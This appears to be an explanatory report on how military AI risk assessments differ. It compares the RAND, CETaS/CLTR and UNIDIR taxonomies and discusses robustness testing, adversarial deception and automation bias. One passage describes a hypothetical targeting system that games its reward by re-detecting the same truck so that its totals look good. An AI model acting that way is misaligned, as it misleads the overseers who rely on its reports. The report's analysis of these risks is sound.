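# Why risk assessments of military AI differ: narrow technical scope and analysis by domain of use

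## What a military AI risk assessment measures

A risk assessment of military artificial intelligence (AI) is a procedure for working out what can go wrong when armed forces use AI, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Defence ministries make such assessments before they buy or field a system. Think tanks, companies, United Nations bodies and humanitarian organisations also make them for their own purposes, and the results differ. Puscas noted in *AI and International Security*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that some organisations concentrate on a narrow concern such as robustness or cybersecurity. Others examine a specific domain of use such as nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems by which leaders receive warning, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders.

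A narrow assessment covers one technical property of a system, while a domain-specific assessment covers one military use as a whole, including the technology, its operators, their procedures and the adversary.

### Military uses of AI

"Military AI" covers very different systems. Target-recognition software picks out vehicles, missile launchers or people in images from drones and satellites. Decision-support systems sort information or recommend actions to a person who decides. Uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles use AI to navigate, to move in swarms, or to steer through the last stretch of an attack after losing contact with their operator. Warning systems search sensor data for signs of an attack, such as a missile launch. Armed forces also use AI for supply and paperwork. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argued that researchers and officials should name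 the particular system they mean, because a criticism of one type often does not apply to another.

The Maven Smart System, a US military command-and-control platform, combines several of these uses. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, the platform brings sensor and intelligence feeds into one interface where users identify targets, weigh responses and track outcomes, and the Pentagon is now extending it to supply chains and force readiness. In the targeting process described in NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*, machine-learning models identify objects and attach a confidence score to each potential target. After someone confirms a target, the system suggests weapons and ranks courses of action, and a human gives the final go-ahead.

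### Robustness, cybersecurity and automation bias

Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when its inputs differ from those its developers used to build and test it. For example, UA.News' *US provides Saudi Arabia with AI targeting tool*, citing Deutsche Welle, lists dust storms, strong winds, changes in the desert landscape and decoys among the things that could make a Maven-like tool less effective in Yemen.

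AI cybersecurity is the protection of an AI system's data, model and outputs against deliberate attack. An attacker might plant false examples in the training data, steal the model or knock the system out of service. Puscas distinguishes cyberattacks, which are malicious, from safety failures, which are unintended. An assessor could classify a decoy as either, since an enemy places it on purpose but never touches the computer. A technically secure system can still do harm through wrong answers or unsafe decisions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, an article on plans at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

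Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They do this partly because they assume the output is neutral and rational, and partly to protect themselves. OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* explains that civil servants who override the software and turn out to be wrong look doubly responsible. Some government systems require officials to write a justification when they go against the advice. People also make the opposite error, often losing trust in a machine after a single failure that they would have forgiven in a colleague, and then ignoring good advice.

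Testing only the software does not measure how many errors get past a human reviewer. Suppose targeting software makes errors on 5 of every 100 targets. An alert reviewer catches four of the errors and misses one, while a reviewer who has come to trust the software catches one and misses four. A tester who examines only the software records an error rate of 5 per cent in both cases.

Speed adds to the difficulty. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack, an average of one every 86 seconds, thanks in part to AI. The average does not measure how long anyone looked at a given target, because many officers work in parallel and planners may have vetted some targets weeks earlier. Still, critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may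 move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

### Three definitions of risk

The most general definition of risk comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Its *Risk management* (2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from the expected result, and it can be good, bad or both. Risk therefore includes the possibility that a targeting tool finds twice as many launchers as expected, as well as the possibility that it finds half as many.

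NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a framework that the agency is now revising, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives an expected loss. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing 50 vehicles is an expected loss of five vehicles. NIST does not require multiplication, and an assessor who fears catastrophes may reasonably give them extra weight.

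The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, builds on both. Its *Advancing accountability in AI* (2023) adds that one should weigh the risks of AI against the risks of doing without it where it could bring crucial benefits, a point Puscas singles out. The OECD's later study of AI in government lists "risks of inaction" as one of five types of risk, meaning forgone savings and a widening gap between public and private capacity. That study covers civilian administration. A military equivalent would be the death of a crew because a missile-detection tool arrived two years late.

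ISO, NIST and the OECD all leave open whose objectives count. ISO wrote its guidelines for risk "faced by organizations", so when an air force applies them, the objectives are the air force's own. People living near a target qualify as stakeholders, a term that covers anyone a decision can affect, but their objectives carry no fixed weight. If the air force expected a certain number of civilian deaths and had set itself no objective about them, those deaths would not count as a deviation. NIST includes individuals, communities, society and the planet among those who can suffer harm. However, it doesn't specify how to weigh harm to one against harm to another, and it expressly declines to prescribe risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation should be ready to bear. The OECD's balance has the same gap, since earlier detection of tanks is a crucial benefit to one army and a loss to the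 army in the tanks.

### Taxonomies and assessments

A risk taxonomy sorts risks into named categories, usually without estimating their likelihood. It is easy to confuse with a risk assessment because both often appear as a table of dangers. ISO divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Identification lists what could happen, and analysis adds the causes, consequences and likelihood of each item. eCampusOntario's *ISO 31000:2018*, a teaching text, defines evaluation as applying criteria to determine the scale, significance and priority of each risk.

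A taxonomy mostly identifies risks. UNIDIR's, for example, does not prioritise them, and Puscas explains that she left this for later discussion among states. That approach is sensible because it is hard to compare estimates without a common vocabulary. But a taxonomy does not show how much more dangerous one category is than another, so two organisations can adopt the same categories and still disagree about the size of each risk, which a commander would want to know.

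### Six choices behind every assessment

An assessor who does more than list risks has to decide whose losses count, what unit of analysis to use, which harms to include, what to compare the AI with, what period to cover, and what evidence to rely on.

Military AI risk assessments differ in which harms they count. A defence ministry has reason to count its own lost soldiers and equipment and its failed missions, while a humanitarian organisation counts the people harmed by strikes. Puscas assesses the risk that AI will make armed conflict more likely or worsen relations between states. She chose this focus because her project supports confidence-building measures, which governments use to reduce mistrust and avoid accidental escalation.

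A military AI risk assessment can examine a model, a weapon that contains the model, an operation that uses the weapon, or the relations between the states involved. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, the US military almost boarded a Chinese commercial vessel after an AI system led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Someone who tests models would see one wrong output among thousands, someone who studies operations would see a failure of checking between analyst and commander, and a diplomat would see a possible crisis between two nuclear powers. Wood and colleagues examine systems apart from their context for reasons of length, but they acknowledge that examining a system alone rarely shows whether its use would be permissible, and that the conditions of use usually matter far more.

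Assessors have to choose which harms to count and how to compare them. Misidentified vehicles, dead civilians, breaches of the law of war, leaked secrets and diplomatic crises have no natural common unit. An assessor can report them separately, without a total, or convert them to a common scale, which requires judging how many lost drones equal one life. Assessors also have to decide how far to trace the consequences. ISO notes that any consequence can escalate through cascading and cumulative effects. An assessor who traces a wrong identification only as far as the wasted missile will record a much smaller harm than one who traces it to the retaliation.

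Whether a system counts as safe depends on the baseline it is compared with. A system that errs in 3 cases out of 100 is an improvement if trained people err in 6. NIST asks for a human baseline of this kind but admits that it is hard to construct, because machines perform tasks differently from people. An assessment can also compare a force with itself before it had AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early US use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after the AI was introduced, with no evidence that the AI reduced it. This comparison is directly relevant to the claim that AI makes strikes more precise, but wars also change in other ways from year to year, so a rise in deaths does not by itself show that the software caused it. Planners who worry about an arms race compare a system with having no AI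 while a rival does, and almost any system can look safer than that.

NIST warns that measuring risk early in a system's life may give different results from measuring it later, since some risks are latent at first and grow as the system adapts. A trial before purchase covers weeks, but a weapon may serve for decades, during which its software, operators and enemies all change. Slow effects, such as officers losing the skill to do the task by hand, would not appear in the trial.

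Laboratory results may differ from what happens in operation. The company that builds a model and the force that deploys it may measure risk differently, and the company may not disclose its methods. Outsiders have even less information. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy forced them to make educated guesses about some systems. NIST cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not show that the risk is high or low.

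### Two faults in one system

A hypothetical example shows how these choices change a result. An army flies 1,000 missions a year with an AI system that has two faults. Fault A is common and wrecks a small drone. Fault B is a false report of attack that starts a war if it occurs during a crisis.

| | Fault A | Fault B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1 in 100 per mission | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Loss each time | 1 unit | 10,000,000 units |
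| Expected loss per year | 1,000 × 1/100 × 1 = 10 units | 1/10,000 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 units |
| Expected sightings in 1,000 test missions | 10 | 0.0001 |

B's expected loss is a hundred times A's. A tester who runs 1,000 missions will see A about ten times, with roughly a 1 in 23,000 chance of never seeing it, but has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing B. The army would have to fly almost 7 million missions to have an even chance of seeing B at least once.

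The tester cannot infer much from B's absence. As a statistical rule of thumb, if a fault does not appear in *n* independent trials, the tester can rule out only rates above about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Here that means 3 per 1,000 missions, or three wars a year. The true rate is about 1 in 10 million missions. A test in which B never appears is therefore compatible with an expected loss from B of anywhere from zero to 30 million units a year. This also assumes that the trials reproduce the conditions that trigger B. If B occurs only in a real crisis with a nervous opponent, no number of flights over a test range will produce it.

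The ranking of the faults also depends on whose losses count. Suppose 99.9 per cent of the damage from B falls on other countries and civilians. An army that counts only its own losses would then put B's damage at 10,000 units per occurrence, or 1 unit a year, making A ten times as serious as B.

Time has a similar effect. Over a service life of 20 years, A causes losses of about 200 units, and everyone involved will have seen it happen. B has a 0.2 per cent chance of occurring in those years. A programme manager looking back at the end will almost certainly find that B caused no losses and that the money spent on preventing it had no visible result.

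If crews without AI, the baseline, made the equivalent of error A in 3 missions out of 100 and never made error B, the AI would save 20 units a year on error A and add 1,000 on error B. A comparison that covered only error A would show a clear improvement.

Testing cannot measure the probability of B, so an analyst has to estimate it from near misses, war games, studies of how separate failures combine, or expert judgement. These sources are much weaker evidence than a count of ten crashes in 1,000 flights. B is the larger risk only if its true probability is above 1 in a million a year, so it would not be the larger risk if the estimate were 100 times too high.

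## Three published taxonomies of military AI risk

Published taxonomies of AI risk differ widely, and Puscas gives two examples. RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, groups risks by the kind of concern they raise. A joint taxonomy from two British bodies, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), groups them by the stage of a system's life at which they arise. Puscas's own taxonomy for UNIDIR separates faults in the technology from effects on global security. She cites the other two straight after describing the split between narrow and domain-specific assessments, but neither fits either type, because both cover many technical properties and many uses.

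The three teams drew on overlapping groups of experts. Puscas interviewed one RAND author, Andrew Lohn, and another, Benjamin Boudreaux, reviewed her study. Anna Knack commented on both Puscas's study and the British paper. The taxonomies therefore probably differ more because of their purposes than because of who supplied the ideas.

### RAND's taxonomy for the US Air Force

In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020) classified the risks of military AI in a study commissioned by the US Air Force's director of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance resources. The Air Force wanted to understand the ethical implications of military AI and how it might change war. The team also asked whether ethical limits left the United States, China or Russia with weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. It finished the research in September 2018,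 but the report became public only in March 2020, and the team warns in the preface that the text does not reflect the state of the subject at publication.

The ethical and legal category covers compliance with the law of armed conflict, accountability, human dignity, and human rights and privacy. Operational risks are ways a system can fail to work as its users intend, including misplaced trust, hacking and tampering with training data, and accidents that emerge when complex systems interact. Strategic risks threaten national objectives. For example, leaders may use force more readily if fewer of their own soldiers are in danger, and fighting between autonomous systems may escalate before diplomats can intervene. Weapons may also spread to terrorists, and AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that many risks fit more than one category.

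The team read the literature on AI and the law of war, along with Chinese and Russian sources, and interviewed 24 experts with a fixed set of questions and five others informally. The interviewers first asked open questions about benefits and risks, then read out short scenarios. In one of these, a radar-homing missile circles over a military base and waits for a human to approve its target. In the next version, it has lost contact with the pilots and attacks by itself. In the last version, the target is close to homes and schools. The missile is the same throughout, so testing the missile alone would not reveal the growing danger to civilians.

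Speed was both the benefit and the risk that the experts mentioned most often. They mentioned faster decisions 13 times and decisions made too fast seven times.

The team then used a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to measure whether experts who mentioned one item on a list also tended to mention the others. Suppose the list of risks is split into two halves, and the number of items each expert mentioned in one half is correlated with the number they mentioned in the other. Alpha is in effect the average result over all possible splits, and a value near 1 means the tendency is strong. Alpha was 0.75 for benefits but only 0.13 for risks, so knowing that an expert mentioned one risk generally gave little clue to whether they would mention another.

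A factor analysis, which looks for answers that tend to occur together, found three loose groups of risks: vulnerabilities and dangerous errors, a higher chance of war, and overconfidence in results. Together they explained 46 per cent of the variation. They do not match the published taxonomy's three categories, since none concerns ethics or law. Ethical worries came up mainly when the interviewers asked about them directly. Eleven experts then named the risk of a machine making a decision that a person should make, nine named too much trust in the machine, and five named no ethical risk.

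These statistics are weak evidence of real disagreement. Twenty-four people is a small sample for a factor analysis. Each expert also used a somewhat different definition of AI, and their time frames ranged from the present to 30 years ahead. Morgan and colleagues decided against more advanced statistics for this reason.

The team also put 26 questions to about 2,500 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Respondents generally wanted a human to authorise any attack that takes a life. They were more willing to accept autonomous weapons if US forces were losing a battle, especially if the enemy was already using such weapons. The survey measured what people find acceptable, which matters for setting a tolerance for risk but can't be used to estimate how often a weapon will fail.

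The taxonomy reflects its American client. After each scenario, the interviewers asked what could go wrong if the United States decided not to use the technology. Morgan and colleagues call it unacceptable to leave military AI to rivals, and they recommend public outreach partly to avoid a backlash that would limit what the military may do. The study therefore treats an ethical objection both as a possible wrong and as a threat to the Air Force's programme. Morgan and colleagues leave out artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or surpass people at every kind of task, because they did not expect it within the 10 to 15 years they considered. They give no probabilities for the risks they include.

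### A life-cycle taxonomy for UK policymakers

Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues wrote *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023) for the British government shortly before it hosted the first global summit on AI safety. CETaS belongs to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and CLTR is an independent think tank concerned with extreme risks. The Institute's Defence and Security Programme provided funding for the research, but the paper covers AI in general. Janjeva and colleagues reviewed five existing frameworks, including those of NIST and the OECD, and illustrated each risk with an example, often a real one.

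They divide the life of a system into three stages:

- Design, training and testing, where the risks are loss of privacy, security vulnerabilities, environmental damage, and dangerous or misaligned capabilities. A misaligned system pursues something other than what its designer intended.
- Deployment and usage, which brings accidents, malicious use, and mismatches in tolerance for error. A model that picks advertisements can be wrong often without much harm, but the same error rate would be serious in a system that decides who receives welfare payments.
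- Longer-term deployment and diffusion, which covers effects on jobs, discrimination, public debate, geopolitical stability and the distribution of power, along with the gradual loss of human judgement.

Janjeva and colleagues want governments to act at the stage where a risk first arises. They match each stage with three kinds of policy, which give officials more information, spread good practice, or create incentives and enforce rules. For the first stage, these include audits by outside firms, testing standards, and licences for developers.

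The main omission for a military reader is lethal autonomous weapons, which Janjeva and colleagues explicitly leave to later, sector-specific guidance. They do count defence among the safety-critical sectors and want humans to keep control of the nuclear deterrent. They also say that their framework does not aim to quantify or compare risks. Some of their remedies, such as rewards for outside researchers who find faults and citizens' assemblies on disruptive technologies, would be hard to apply to secret systems, because a defence ministry could not easily open a classified targeting model to outsiders.

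### UNIDIR's taxonomy for states

Puscas wrote for governments that may be each other's adversaries. UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the United Nations, and its security and technology programme was funded by five European states and Microsoft. She interviewed seven experts, drew on technical and policy literature, and adapted the structure of an earlier taxonomy of the security risks facing commercial space missions. Her study lays the groundwork for confidence-building measures, which in the past have included exchanges of information, verification and limits on military activity.

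One cluster contains risks of the technology, including safety failures, cyberattacks, and risks that come from the way people use a system (human–machine interaction risks). Puscas illustrates a safety failure with a target-recognition system that earns a reward for every military truck it detects. The system may learn to circle a small area and identify the same truck repeatedly. It would then keep earning rewards without finding more trucks, and someone who read only the totals could think it had found a convoy.

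The other cluster contains risks to global security. Puscas's *AI Risks Taxonomy*, the short version of the study, describes miscalculation as an incorrect or biased reading of a situation, an adversary's intent or the wider competition between states. Escalation is an intended or unintended increase in the scope and intensity of a conflict. Proliferation is the spread of weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and of AI itself.

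Puscas stresses that the categories interact. The US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system shows why human risks need their own category. In the early 2000s, the system was involved in attacks on friendly forces. According to Puscas, it did not technically fail, but operators trusted it too much and worked with poorly designed interfaces.

Her taxonomy has no category for the law of war, accountability or human dignity because she focuses on armed conflict and relations between states. An unlawful strike that causes no international crisis would therefore appear only as a fault in the technology or its use. She proposes no remedies because UNIDIR planned to explore them in the second phase of the project.

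### One mislabelled vehicle in three taxonomies

Suppose an army's target-recognition model labels a civilian fuel lorry near a border as a missile launcher. An operator confirms the target, the strike kills the driver, and the neighbouring state believes its territory is under attack. The table shows where each part of this event would most naturally fit in the three taxonomies.

| Part of the event | Morgan and colleagues | Janjeva and colleagues | Puscas |
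|---|---|---|---|
| The training images contained too few lorries of this type | Operational: trust and reliability | Arises in design and training, appears as an accident in deployment | Safety |
| Alternatively, an enemy marked the lorry to fool the model | Operational: adversarial attack | Design and training: security vulnerability | Cybersecurity |
| The operator accepted the label without checking | Operational: trust and reliability | Deployment: accident or irresponsible deployment | Human–machine interaction |
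| The strike killed a civilian | Ethical and legal: law of armed conflict, accountability | No category specific to war | No separate category |
| The neighbouring state prepared to retaliate | Strategic: escalation management | Longer term: geopolitical instability | Miscalculation, escalation |

The taxonomies differ more in the remedies they propose than in the names they give the risks. Morgan and colleagues recommend that in most cases a person should authorise each use of lethal force. In this case an operator did authorise the strike, so that rule alone would have changed nothing. They also recommend training operators in realistic conditions so that they trust the system neither too much nor too little, which might have helped if the exercises had included wrong labels. But they want some weapons to be capable of full autonomy when the tactical situation requires it, and then no operator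 would be there to catch the mistake.

A reader applying Janjeva and colleagues' paper would start with the training data. Testing standards and an independent audit might have revealed that the model had rarely seen such lorries, and correcting the model then would protect every unit that later used it. If the error still reached the field, monitoring and shared incident reports could help other users. The paper offers much less guidance on what the operator should have done in the minutes before the strike.

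The neighbour's reaction matters most for Puscas's purpose. Two governments could agree in advance to notify each other quickly of unintended strikes near the border. Such an agreement might prevent a war, even though it would not save the driver.

Choosing between these remedies requires figures that none of the taxonomies contains. If the model wrongly labelled 10 civilian vehicles a year as targets and operators caught half of the errors, there would be five wrongful strikes a year. Better training data that halved the model's errors would reduce the number to 2.5. Training operators to catch 80 per cent of errors would reduce it to two, and doing both would reduce it to one. An agreement between the governments would lower the chance that a strike leads to retaliation, but not the number of strikes. If operators were already catching 95 per cent of errors, training them further could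 prevent at most half a strike a year.

### The same words for different risks

One version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that collects risks from published classifications, listed 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Two frameworks can describe the same danger in different words, so there may be fewer than 1,725 separate dangers. The total is only indirect evidence of inconsistent vocabulary, since frameworks with different subjects could also produce a long list. The three taxonomies here show the inconsistency more directly.

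The three taxonomies classify proliferation risks differently, for example, so a ministry that added up those risks across the documents would be counting different things. Morgan and colleagues use "proliferation" for the spread of AI-enabled weapons and tools to more states, criminals and terrorists. Puscas also includes the spread of biological and chemical weapons that AI helps someone to design. Janjeva and colleagues put AI-designed biological weapons under malicious use in the deployment stage.

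"Operational" is also ambiguous. In RAND's taxonomy, an operational risk is a failure of a system to function as intended. Puscas mentions another possible classification that would separate risks at the tactical and operational levels, where "operational" refers to a level of military planning. Janjeva and colleagues use "assurance" in two ways in the same paper. A failure of assurance means that people cannot adequately monitor or control a system, but elsewhere AI assurance means audits, standards and other ways of building confidence in a system.

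Taxonomies can also agree on a problem but use different terms for it. When a system formally completes its task but defeats the designer's intention, Puscas calls this a specification problem and places it under safety. Janjeva and colleagues discuss much the same problem twice, as misalignment during design and as a specification failure during deployment. Someone searching their paper for only one of these terms would miss part of the discussion. Janjeva and colleagues expected contradictions between frameworks to become more likely as more frameworks appeared.

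### Can a taxonomy avoid setting priorities?

RAND's list has 11 entries, the British one has 12 and UNIDIR's has six, but none of them helps a commander with a limited budget decide what to fix first. RAND ranked the risks its interviewees raised, but only by number of mentions. Experts may mention a risk because it is familiar or has recently been in the news, so the seven mentions of hasty decisions don't show how dangerous they are compared with a risk mentioned once.

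Puscas left it to states to rank the risks. This suits a UN institute, because a ranking that reflected the fears of a few military powers could alienate other states before discussions began. UNIDIR has since asked states in regional consultations which risks concern them most. Waiting for states to agree is less useful to an army that must decide this year whether to spend money on better training data or better operator training.

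A taxonomy that doesn't rank risks can still favor some over others. A risk without a category is easy to overlook when officials use the list as an agenda. UNIDIR's taxonomy has a category for cybersecurity but none for the law of war, which in practice puts cybersecurity ahead. The level of detail has a similar effect. Morgan and colleagues divide ethical and legal risks into four entries, so a meeting that went through their list entry by entry would spend more time on those risks than if they were grouped into one.

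Janjeva and colleagues instead set priorities among remedies. They say governments should first try to prevent harm, as early in the life cycle as possible, and then limit the damage from whatever they fail to prevent. CLTR has since done more work on limiting damage. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises CLTR's September 2025 report on how well prepared the UK is for AI-related security incidents, such as disruption to critical infrastructure or misuse by malicious actors. Emergency planning depends less on an exact ranking of risks, because the same arrangements can often serve for several types of incident.

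## Assessments centred on robustness

All three taxonomies include the risk that a system that works in its developers' tests will fail elsewhere, and a robustness assessment tries to measure that risk. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. People also find unfamiliar terrain harder, but a model's accuracy can fall sharply after a change that a person would expect to be irrelevant, a weakness engineers call brittleness.

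Armed forces usually measure robustness as part of test and evaluation, their formal process for checking that a system meets its requirements and works in realistic conditions. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that technical communities use "robustness" in two senses. Some mean that small changes in the input barely affect the output, and others mean that the system's worst performance is still acceptable. A model that labels every vehicle a lorry is robust in the first sense, because its output never changes, but not in the second, because it mislabels every other type of vehicle.

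### How a robustness test works

A typical test has five steps:

1. Testers fix the task and the operating conditions, for example naming the type of vehicle in daylight images from a drone flying at 500 to 1,500 metres.
2. They collect images for which they know the right answer and which the developers did not use in training. The share that the model gets right is its baseline accuracy.
3. They change one condition at a time, such as the weather, the sensor, the camera angle or the terrain, and measure accuracy again.
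4. They combine conditions and add deception, such as netting, decoys or patterns designed to mislead the model.
5. They compare the results with what the mission requires and tell users when not to rely on the system.

Changing one condition at a time is difficult. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) reports that existing sets of infrared drone images differ in sensor, altitude, viewpoint, weather, time of day and surroundings. If a model does worse on one set than on another, any of these differences could be responsible.

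### Average and worst-case accuracy

Let *c*(*x*) be 1 if the model labels image *x* correctly and 0 if it does not. For *n* test images,

average accuracy = (1/*n*) × Σ *c*(*x*ᵢ).

Now let *T* be the set of changes that the testers allow, including no change at all, and let *t*(*x*) be image *x* after change *t*. Then

worst-case accuracy = (1/*n*) × Σ min *c*(*t*(*x*ᵢ)), taking the minimum over every *t* in *T*.

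An image therefore counts as correct only if the model gets it right under every allowed change.

For example, suppose testers photograph ten vehicles uncovered, under branches and under netting.

| | Uncovered | Branches | Netting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles recognised, out of 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% | 60% |

The model's average accuracy over all 30 images is 73 per cent. If 80 per cent of the vehicles in the field are uncovered and the rest are split evenly between branches and netting, its expected accuracy is 85 per cent. Its worst-case accuracy is 40 per cent, because it misses different vehicles under different covers and recognises only four of the ten in all three conditions. The worst-case figure applies to an enemy who knows which cover hides each vehicle from the model. An enemy who puts netting over everything would reduce accuracy to 60 per cent.

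Adding a third kind of cover to the test could lower the worst-case figure but never raise it. The worst-case figure from testing is therefore an upper limit on the system's worst-case performance against everything an enemy might try.

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, possibly with different methods. A standard test plan samples a range of conditions and assumes that performance changes smoothly between them. This works for most aircraft, and engineers know the main exceptions, such as the sudden changes near the speed of sound. No comparable theory predicts where a machine-learning model will fail, and the failures may lie between the test points. For the worst case, the guidebook suggests searching for failures by using each test result to choose the next test. Mathematical proofs can sometimes also establish an upper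 limit on a model's error.

### The US Air Force experiment described in 2021

An experimental Air Force target-recognition program became a standard example of brittleness after Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, described it in public. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well under perfect conditions. It first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence was 90 per cent.

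Simpson worried more about the program's high confidence than its low accuracy. A model is well calibrated if about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct. An intelligence unit might check by hand only detections with confidence below 80 per cent. If the program reported 90 per cent confidence for each of 100 detections, the unit would check none of them, although about 75 would be wrong.

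Military Times repeats both figures and dates the experiment to 2021, but describes the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", whereas Simpson described a test in which the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed. His account doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy, and it omits the number of images and the accuracy before the change. The experiment is good evidence that a model can be confidently wrong, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

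Simpson blamed the problem on training with the wrong data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software. Better data may be hard to get, since photographing Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle is much harder than photographing pedestrians. Developers therefore increasingly train models on artificial images, but testers have to check that those images resemble real ones closely enough.

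Maven, the targeting system already in use, also becomes less accurate in bad conditions. Military Times, citing Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. A fair comparison would need the analysts' accuracy in the same weather, because people also see less in bad weather.

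### DARPA's work on deceptive inputs

Unlike bad weather, an enemy deliberately looks for a model's weaknesses. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, started the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme to develop defences against deceptive inputs. In its announcement, DARPA (2019) cited an altered stop sign that a person could still read easily but that a model mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Existing defences protected models only against specific, predefined attacks, and GARD aimed to provide broader protection.

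GARD also built a shared testbed called Armory. DARPA (2021) described how it lets researchers run a defence against known attacks in a relevant scenario, then alter the scenario and run it again. The scenarios matter because evaluations of robustness often rely on simple measures that may have little to do with security, according to a description of GARD by the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E. A defence might withstand tiny changes to individual pixels but fail against a printed patch on a lorry's roof. DARPA planned to wind the project down in fiscal 2024, and DefenseScoop (2024) reported that some of GARD's tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Attacks that tamper with training data or steal a model belong mainly to cybersecurity assessments.

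More recent research tests deception and weather together. *ARMOR* (2026) presents a training method for detectors that search aerial images, and tests it with simulated bad weather and deceptive patches. In bad weather, the patches reduced an undefended detector's confidence from 0.47 to 0.23. The confidence of a detector given ordinary extra training fell from 0.65 to about 0.35, while that of one trained with the new method was 0.90 without patches and at least 0.71 with them. The usual threshold for reporting an object is 0.50, so bad weather alone put the undefended detector below it. These figures are confidence scores, and the Air Force experiment showed that a detector's confidence may not match its accuracy.

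### Tests on military vehicles in 2025 and 2026

In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, measured how well models recognise partly hidden vehicles. They tested versions of CLIP, a kind of model that matches images with text and can therefore sort vehicles into named types without being trained specifically for that task. They collected about 50 public images of each of 18 types of military vehicle and covered each image with simulated rain, snow, bars or other obstructions, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5.

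Their measure of robustness is the normalised area under the curve (NAUC). If *A*₀ is accuracy on clear images and *A*₁ to *A*₂₀ are the accuracies at the 20 levels of obstruction, then

NAUC = (1/*A*₀) × (1/20) × Σ (*A*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ₊₁)/2, for *i* from 0 to 19.

This is the average accuracy over all levels of obstruction, as a percentage of the accuracy on clear images. A model that lost no accuracy would score 100 per cent, but no useful model could, because nothing is visible at full obstruction.

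Scattered obstructions reduced accuracy more than solid ones. With about 80 per cent of the image covered, one model's accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points when the obstruction was solid bars and by 60.2 points when it was rain. Solid bars leave whole pieces of the vehicle visible, while rain interrupts every part of it.

Training the model on military vehicles had a more complicated effect. The last column of this table shows the average accuracy over all levels of snow, calculated by multiplying NAUC by clear-image accuracy.

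| Training on military vehicles | Accuracy on clear images | NAUC in snow | Average accuracy in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| Final layer only | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
| Whole model | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% |

The untrained model is the most robust by NAUC, but the fully trained model clearly has the best average accuracy in snow, and an army would prefer it. Its NAUC is lower because it has more accuracy to lose. The result for the model with only its final layer trained is more worrying. It was far better than the untrained model on clear images, but with 30 per cent of the image covered in snow it was right 43.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.1 per cent for the untrained model. A buyer who saw only the clear-image results would not have known this. Van Woerden and colleagues ran each test once, and their snow consisted of small grey dots, so the exact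 figures may not carry over to a real snowstorm.

Real camouflage is harder to test because there are few pictures of it. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses 15 types of vehicle but has camouflaged images of only seven. It has 93 images with foliage, 141 with netting and 69 with multi-spectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from more than one kind of sensor. With 69 images, a measured accuracy of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The images come from the web, and most show the vehicle close up and clearly visible. They are therefore a much better test of whether a model can tell similar vehicles apart under camouflage than of whether it would find a well-hidden one.

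A European consortium instead recorded its own images. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 video frames of people and vehicles at military sites in France and Norway. Only consortium members have these frames, so no public model could have been trained on them. The detectors had been trained on civilian images.

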